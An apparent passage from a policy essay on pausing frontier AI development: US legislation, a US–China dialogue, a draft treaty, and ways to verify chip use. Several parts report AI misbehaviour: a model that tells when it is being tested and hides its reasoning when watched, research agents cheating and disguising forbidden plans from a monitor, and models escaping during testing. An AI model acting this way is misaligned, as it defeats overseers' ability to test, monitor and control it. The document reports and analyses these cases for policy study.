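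Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. Regulators will miss some dangers, and a company that could escape lawsuits by completing the required paperwork would have less reason to look for them itself.

### Congress, the president and the states

Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that he replied to Amodei's September essay by saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Tom's Hardware quotes him in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". His signing of the accord suggests he accepts some oversight, provided it doesn't hold American companies back.

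The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. With every member voting, that would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override. A mandatory slowdown before the next president takes office in January 2029 therefore depends on changing Trump's mind or winning over many Republicans in Congress.

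In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That puts pressure on both parties to act, but it doesn't show that voters want slower AI development. Someone worried about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could have given the same answer.

Several efforts are under way:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking this bill. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.
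- **A House caucus.** Two Democrats and a Republican will lead the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.
- **A business roadmap.** The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

The disclosure rules in Trahan's draft could make a later slowdown easier to enforce but would not impose one. Casar and Sanders's bill to outlaw superintelligence goes much further, and will presumably have even more trouble attracting Republicans. Democrats also disagree about who should handle the issue. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, did not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

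States may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A strict California law could slow several leading developers at once, unless Congress preempted it by passing a federal law that overrides state laws.

Trahan's new draft would reportedly preempt only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules. Amodei similarly wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. OpenAI published a framework around the same time, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it described preemption in far more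 detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that federal oversight would need. If Congress enacted preemption first, states would lose their powers before anything had replaced them.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress doesn't usually override state laws without a federal replacement, which suggests it will want one for AI too. Major deals on preemption have tended to be bipartisan, and to come when companies fear a growing patchwork of state rules more than a single federal rule. New state laws could therefore push developers to accept federal limits that they would otherwise resist. But the companies would probably ask for broad preemption in return, and if the federal law were weak, frontier developers could end up freer than they are now.

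### Pledges by employees

Employees could try to slow development without waiting for their managers or Congress. In a conditional pledge, researchers at several companies would each promise to stop working on more capable models once enough others had made the same promise. For example, the pledge might take effect when half the research staff at each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed. Until then everyone would keep working, so nobody would risk being the first to stop. An Anthropic researcher would need to trust the OpenAI researchers who had signed, but not OpenAI's management.

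The July statement shows that employees of rival companies can organise quickly, but its signatories asked for much less, and they were only a small share of each company's staff. Jacob Coxon gave up more in September when he resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His departure drew a lot of attention, but a company can replace one researcher much more easily than half its staff.

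Competition law exempts employees who organise over pay and working conditions, but it is unclear whether a court would apply the exemption to a refusal to build a more capable product. Employers might also dismiss people who stopped work. The pledge would become less effective as AI systems took over more of the research, so employees probably have more power to slow development now than they will later. For the same reason, a strike over recursive self-improvement might come too late if researchers waited for clear proof that it was happening.

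### Who should set the pace

Karpf's question about who should set the pace is hard for the companies to answer. He grants that Amodei believes what he says about danger, but thinks Anthropic's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, which can happen even if no one lies about the risks.

ProMarket describes a related tactic called "anticompetitive acquiescence", in which a company accepts a cost because it will hurt competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs each developer $100 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.2% of it, while one with $200 million would lose half. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) makes the same point about Amodei's plan, and adds that large firms have more influence over common standards. A slowdown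 could also protect the leaders by making it harder for others to catch up, and an antitrust exemption would let the leaders discuss its terms together. Anthropic has invited suspicion of such motives by setting a low compute threshold in its draft legislation, which could cover developers well behind the leaders.

Amodei replies that the regulation he supports falls entirely or mainly on frontier companies. His position on state laws and liability also counts against the simplest version of the capture theory, since a company looking for protection would usually want neither. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his five principles would let the government block Anthropic's own models. Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to police itself therefore fits the September plan better than the November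 one.

Khan proposes enforcing existing laws against "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" instead of relying on the companies' advice. This would avoid creating new barriers for small developers. But those laws are poorly suited to dangers that arise before a product exists, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a prototype that was never for sale.

The capture objection is a good reason to reject a private pact protected by an exemption. It is weaker against a public regulator whose rules apply only to the largest developers, because Congress can raise the threshold, pay the evaluators and give small companies a say. Still, the regulator would need staff who understand how to train frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies it would regulate.

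## Agreement between the United States and China, and how to check it

No American law or agreement would bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. The most common objection to a pause is that Chinese developers would continue while American ones stopped, until China had the most capable AI. Amodei told CBS News in September that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Whether the objection holds depends on who pauses and how soon each side would detect cheating by the other.

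### When a pause would give up the American lead

If the United States alone paused for a year, China would probably take the lead, since Chinese models are seven or eight months behind on most estimates. Supporters of a halt accept this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause.

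If both countries stop, the gap between them stays roughly the same, and the danger is that one of them continues in secret. If China did so, its hidden project would have to close the whole American lead, and it would probably move slowly because it couldn't openly use large data centres or recruit staff. A project working at a fraction f of normal speed needs L/f months to close a lead of L months. Closing an eight-month lead would take 16 months at half speed and 32 months at quarter speed. The United States would have that long to discover the project and restart its own development, so imperfect inspections could still protect the lead.

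This margin could disappear, however. Spies who copied the weights of the best American model would close the gap at once. A hidden project might also speed up if AI systems were doing most of its research. A joint pause therefore needs good protection for model weights, and it would be safer before AI research is largely automated than afterwards.

China has no such margin. A secret American project would be ahead from the first day, so Beijing has at least as much reason as Washington to insist on strict inspections.

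Some Chinese researchers also feel trapped in the race. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him within a year at the specialised programming he loves. He wrote that if he delayed the work, other companies' models would develop anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The July signatories made the same argument. But Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply with everyone, which suggests that an appeal from Anthropic is unlikely to persuade people like him.

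### What the two governments have said

Trump cites the race with China as a reason to reject a slowdown. On 14 September he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that nothing else would matter if Beijing took the lead. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that in November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". In the same speech he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He seems willing to discuss accidents with other countries, but not limits on what American companies may build.

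Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile for a different reason. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures to which its editorial objected:

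- a ban on selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them
- a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one
- stronger security to stop the theft of model weights

The newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. It also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. An editorial is not a negotiating position, and protecting model weights would help any pause that China joined. But the objection to slowing China before negotiating is reasonable, since a country has little reason to stop racing just after its rival has increased its lead.

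Chinese officials worry about AI. Chen Yixin, a top security official, wrote that hostile forces could use it to threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. This is mostly a fear of foreign power, so it could drive China to develop AI faster.

Xi Jinping is more open to international rules than Trump is, but he also wants AI to spread. In July he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). As part of this effort, he has promoted open-source AI. Publishing the weights of frontier models would make a pause harder to enforce, because anyone with enough chips could train them further.

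A foreign negotiator would have people to talk to in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 whose leading figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. It also reports that Chinese officials and experts had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. However, the association mainly represented China abroad and did not seem designed to test frontier models, so a treaty would need another Chinese body to do that.

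### What the dialogue has produced

On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November.

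According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text calls the governments' dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. More importantly, the announcement gave no starting date for the communication channel for AI incidents and did not specify which incidents would trigger its use or what each side would reveal, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

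In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a runaway American agent did this in China, the channel could keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack, but it would not slow anyone's research.

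Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but disputes over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

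China's state news agency gave a less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the countries should ensure "AI remains under human control". Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, agreeing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise included a way to check that it was being kept.

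Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He may be right for now, but shared testing methods and a common definition of a serious incident are also prerequisites for a later treaty. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

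Scher and colleagues propose something far stronger than the dialogue. Their draft would forbid every member country to develop superintelligence, or to allow activities that bring it materially closer. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that could admit other members. The main provisions are:

- **Training.** Runs above 10^24 operations are illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
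- **Chips.** Governments find existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia model for data centres, has to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Inspections.** Inspectors at first have continuing physical access to the chips. They also check that permitted training uses only approved methods.
- **Research.** Countries ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars can continue.
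- **Enforcement.** Members refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. They answer violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and may go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

The training limit is about a thousandth of a 2026 frontier run. It would have blocked DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. People could keep using existing models, but new general-purpose models would have to be small by 2026 standards.

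The limit on unmonitored chips fits the training limit fairly well. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to perform 10^22. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster therefore couldn't easily train a forbidden model but could run many small experiments. This is one reason the draft also restricts research. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a job that needs 16 chips now would fit on one within three years.

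The treaty would last until members no longer considered AI development catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Conditions for ending it could include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have major drawbacks. Members would give up useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would surrender its technological lead. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

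However, the draft could preserve the American lead in one respect, because American companies could keep using their existing models while Chinese companies could not legally train new ones to match them. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as guaranteed access to American models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the full agreement. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence. The US–China dialogue could become the first stage, but neither government has publicly committed to the later ones.

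### Finding the chips

Before signing such a treaty, each side would want to know that the other couldn't evade it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A country that cheated would have to defeat every layer in use, though many of the technical ones still need to be built and tested. Inspectors would also have to find the chips first.

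| Method | What it would catch | What exists today | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Large numbers of missing chips | Sales records and export licences | Smuggled chips |
| Power and heat | Large secret data centres | Satellites and electricity records | Small sites |
| Job inspections | Forbidden training at known sites | Company logs and early research on methods | Work at unknown sites |
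| Features in the chips | False claims about what a chip ran | Chips that can prove which software they run | Old chips and successful tampering |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Spy agencies and some legal protection | Small, loyal teams |

A register of AI chips would start at the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors could record each chip at TSMC's factories, follow it to a data centre and check at intervals that it hadn't moved. China also makes AI chips, so the register would need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

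Chips already sold are a bigger problem. New chips may eventually outnumber them, but Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the total. They propose looking for hidden chips by combining sales records and compulsory reporting with electricity data, surprise inspections and intelligence. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

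Suppose a country hides 1,600 H100s in 100 rooms, with 16 in each. Together they could perform 10^24 operations in 18 days, or in about five weeks if slow connections between the rooms halved their efficiency. Developers have already trained models across distant sites. In 2024, for example, the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers on three continents.

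Satellites would be unlikely to find those rooms. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so each room would need about 22 kilowatts, roughly what 18 American homes use. A site with 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts and heavy cooling equipment, and infrared cameras could pick up its waste heat.

The same hidden chips would need about 50 years to complete a frontier run of 10^27 operations. Counting chips and monitoring power use could therefore enforce a limit near today's frontier much more reliably than the lower limit in the draft treaty. A low limit leaves more room for error in judging which models are dangerous, but it also makes cheating easier to hide.

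### Checking what the chips do

At a known data centre, inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were serving customers or training a forbidden model. They could combine several methods that Baker and colleagues examine:

1. The operator keeps a complete, tamper-proof log of the jobs on its chips.
2. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines, show whether the traffic matches the log.
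3. A computer that both sides trust repeats random pieces of the logged work and compares the results.
4. Power sensors help to show whether the chips did more work than the log contains.

Random checks can detect a forbidden training run even if inspectors repeat only a small share of the logged computation. If they repeat 1% of the logged pieces and the run has to falsify 500 of them, the chance that they miss all 500 is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. This works only if the log covers all the computation. Inspectors also need a way to distinguish fraud from harmless rounding differences, because chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation.

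Reinforcement learning would be harder to spot than pretraining because it looks a lot like ordinary use of a model. An operator could disguise some of this training as customer requests unless inspectors also checked whether the model's weights had changed.

Security features inside the chips could reduce the need for visits. A chip with a secret key could sign a record of what it had run, and inspectors could check the signature remotely. Some Nvidia chips can already prove which low-level software they are running, but that reveals much less than a full record of everything they have run. Scher and colleagues doubt that such methods would suffice on their own, since an owner of hidden chips could refuse software updates.

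China might also distrust security features designed in America. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Separate devices that both countries had designed and examined might be more acceptable. These would still have to confirm that an operator was obeying the rules without revealing its customers' data or model weights. Each government would also want to be sure the devices could not be used to sabotage its computers.

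### Watching people as well as machines

Monitoring chips isn't enough to enforce a treaty that restricts research, because someone can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a small, legal cluster. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect those who report violations and watch for experts who suddenly stop publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and he warned Stalin that the United States was probably building a bomb.

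Whistleblowers would probably protect China more than the United States, because exposing a secret project is safer in a country with a free press and independent courts. The United States would have to rely more on its spies. Both countries would find a small team hard to detect, but turning its discovery into a frontier model would require many more chips and engineers, which would make the team easier to catch.

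### Three earlier agreements

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Although there were no inspectors, researchers seem to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar recommended that most of the work resume under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health then attached rules to its grants.

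The moratorium was easy to keep because it lasted only about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and involved a small group of laboratories that depended heavily on public money. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI developers have far more money at stake than those laboratories did. A short pause on one dangerous kind of training would resemble this case much more than the draft treaty does.

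Nuclear safeguards have lasted for decades because bomb material is hard to make and possible to count. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks it with measurements, seals and cameras. In return, these countries gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. But in 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly on a site they had been visiting. Governments responded with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Another weakness is that countries can withdraw from the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

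Scher and colleagues credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear powers, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built weapons. They think a similar record would be disastrous with superintelligence, because one project anywhere could threaten everyone. Their draft agreement is also stricter with the strongest countries than the nuclear treaty, which let five states keep their weapons. The draft would require the United States and China to stop development too.

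The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union had helped write it but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in apparently civilian institutes. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

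A limit on large training runs is much more likely to hold than a ban on research. Frontier training runs, like the production of nuclear material, need scarce equipment that inspectors could count. Research on algorithms is harder to check because, as in biology, a small laboratory can be used for either innocent or forbidden work. The Soviet biological weapons program is especially worrying for a treaty that relies on whistleblowers, because thousands of people kept it secret for more than a decade.

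### Slowing China instead

The United States could also try to slow China without its consent. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In September Amodei called for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and for action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. American developers could then use part of their lead to work on safety. If stricter controls extended the lead from eight months to 12, for example, they could slow down by four months and still be eight months ahead.

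Using chip export controls to gain time for a pause requires neither China's signature nor Chinese inspectors, a large advantage while the two governments trust each other so little. But it still requires an agreement or a law at home, because a longer lead over China doesn't give OpenAI a longer lead over Anthropic. Without common rules, the American companies would probably use the extra months to race each other. The controls also have many of the same gaps as a treaty. Chinese companies can buy smuggled chips, rent computing abroad, make their own chips, or train their models on the answers of American models.

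The controls may make a later agreement harder to reach. They give Chinese leaders a reason to see talk of safety as a way to keep China behind, which is how Global Times read Amodei's essay. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for foreigners to monitor than exports from Taiwan. This second effect may be modest, since Singer and colleagues found that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency at every stage of AI production.

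Supporters of the controls could reply that China will negotiate seriously only once it doubts that it can win. McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. But a country falling further behind might take greater risks, as players did in the experiment on unsafe AI races. The events of 2026 don't settle this. The two governments agreed on a dialogue while the controls were in force, but only after Bessent had left the controls out of the discussion, and the dialogue has not covered the speed of development.

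The United States could also offer to ease the controls and sell China more chips if both countries accepted inspections. The chips would go to registered data centres, which would help with verification, but China could keep them if the agreement collapsed. In November Bessent said that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and he did not offer to ease the restrictions in return for limits on training.

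## What extra time would buy, and what delay would cost

Even a perfectly enforced pause would only provide time. How much it helped would depend on how people used that time, and they would have to weigh any gains against the delay in AI's benefits.

### Whether today's models are worth stopping to study

Amodei thinks nobody in 2023 had a good answer when asked what they would do with a pause. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, which is why he hopes for an extra year or two.

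He is probably right about the newest dangers, since nobody in 2023 could have studied a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face. But the comparison with bacteria goes too far. In the August 2026 study described below, researchers developed safety methods on models much weaker than GPT-4, and the methods still worked on somewhat larger ones. Developers could also have written the shared safety protocols that the 2023 letter proposed, whatever their models could do.

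A deeper disagreement is whether any amount of careful work would be enough. Amodei argues that developers can change the odds of disaster through training, safeguards and a willingness to hold models back, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems in practice, but thinks Amodei merely asserts that the same approach will work for superintelligence. If thezvi is right, an extra year or two would mainly let researchers find out that they need much longer.

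### What the time would be for

Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists four areas where Amodei wants companies to use the extra time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing. Operational excellence means running AI systems carefully and securely. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, so that researchers can judge it by more than its answers. Amodei also wants more time for public deliberation.

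| Work | What it needs most | What a pause would add |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Engineers | A chance to shut systems down for repairs |
| Alignment training | Researchers and chips | Staff and chips from capability work |
| Interpretability | Researchers and years of work | A chance to catch up with current models |
| Testing | Capable models and long trials | Time to finish trials before the next model |
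| Public deliberation | Calendar time | Time to decide before the technology changes |

A company can move researchers and chips from capability work to safety work without pausing training, as Anthropic began to do before its November delay. A pause makes the transfer easier, since the company falls behind less if its rivals have stopped too.

Calendar time is harder to replace. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and a company can run many of these trials at once but can't shorten any of them. Legislation takes even longer, and a mandatory American slowdown may have to wait for a new president in 2029, so a pause of a year or two might end before the public had made any binding decision.

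Interpretability may also need longer than Amodei's year or two. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that AI was further ahead than efforts to understand it. He bet that within five to ten years, interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models. AI assistance might shorten that, but a two-year pause would cover only part of the original estimate.

Testing needs better methods as well as more time. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested. The model also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Repeating the same tests for another six months would not show how such a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

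Some preparations don't involve AI companies. Noah Smith, whose blog published Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, fears that AI will help someone design a devastating virus, and he suggests using the time to improve security around biological laboratories. Better security would help even if the dangerous model came from a developer that ignored the pause.

### How fast safety research moves

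If AI can do much of the safety research, a short pause could be worth much more than it would have been in 2023. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this in a study by researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to reduce one failure at a time:

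1. Four other agents surveyed existing research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Each researcher agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before it saw any results.
3. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. It rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used the test data.
4. The agent trained a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
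5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
6. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A new method's score on each benchmark was the percentage by which it narrowed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This kept the agents from concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

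For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. But the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two runs on sycophancy, for instance, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150.

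Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people couldn't see how their methods performed and then improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winning method look better than it is. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can easily try many ideas than that their ideas are better than people's.

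Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to what a frontier developer would need during a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for a few days' work, but the test covered only the ten failures in the study, and the researchers did not check whether such gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

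These results suggest that days or weeks of automated work might make a lot of progress on failures that developers can already measure. The case for a pause of a year or two therefore rests mainly on failures that are harder to notice or measure. Some may be so rare in current models that nobody has written a test for them, or may appear only in more capable models.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, 2026) explains why agents may be much less reliable on that kind of work. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. An agent might sabotage the research, or people and agents might fail to find a solution and know it. But even an honest agent could produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither it nor its human supervisors noticed. Developers would then end a pause because they wrongly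 believed the next model was safe.

Researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) by the agents in Anthropic's study. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the winning methods involved cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, so the low rate doesn't show how a more determined agent would behave.

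Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Another year of research on both could therefore widen the gap. A pause would do more for safety if it stopped capability research too, or at least restricted it as tightly as the training of new models.

### Pausing too early or too late

Researchers learn most from a system that closely resembles the one they are worried about, which is a reason to wait before pausing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-authored the 2013 racing model, recommends that, under many assumptions, developers move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He adds that if a pause comes too early, people might think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

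His model assumes that safety improves in bursts. In one version, work on the finished system reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months. The rate then drops to 25% a year for one year and 5% a year for the next five. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after the first burst and 10.5% a year later, but would still be about 8% after another five years. Most of the benefit comes early, so the best pause in this example lasts about 1.3 years.

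These rates are assumptions, and the model places all the danger at launch. Bostrom notes that a real launch might be gradual but expects the main considerations to still apply. That is doubtful if a system could escape during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July, because a pause before release would come too late.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized Bostrom as concluding that slowing down might make sense "at the very end of the exponential, but it’s risky". One risk is that nobody knows where the end is. Suppose developers will lose control at some point in the next 12 months, with every moment equally likely. A pause in month m then has a 1 − m/12 chance of being in time. Suppose also that the research it allows is worth m points, because researchers learn more from later models. The expected value of the pause is m(1 − m/12), which is highest in month six. Pausing in month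 two or ten would be worth only a little over half as much.

Real developers would get some warning, which could justify waiting longer. But warnings might be harder to recognise if models can tell when they are being tested. Amodei feared in September that a dangerous swarm could be six to twelve months away, so a company that waited for certainty could easily act too late.

### What people would give up

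Each day of delay could lead to more deaths if more capable AI would have brought new treatments. Bostrom says that about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, many of them from disease and ageing. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* asked how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, an 18-month delay in its treatments would mean 1.5 million more deaths. The true number could be far higher or lower, since nobody knows how much medical progress depends on the next generation of AI.

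Some of AI's medical benefits would continue during a pause. Rodriguez points out that people could still use current models if companies stopped building more powerful ones, and she thinks today's models alone could transform medicine. New drugs also have to go through clinical trials. If there are already more promising drugs than hospitals can test, a pause would delay new treatments by less than its full length.

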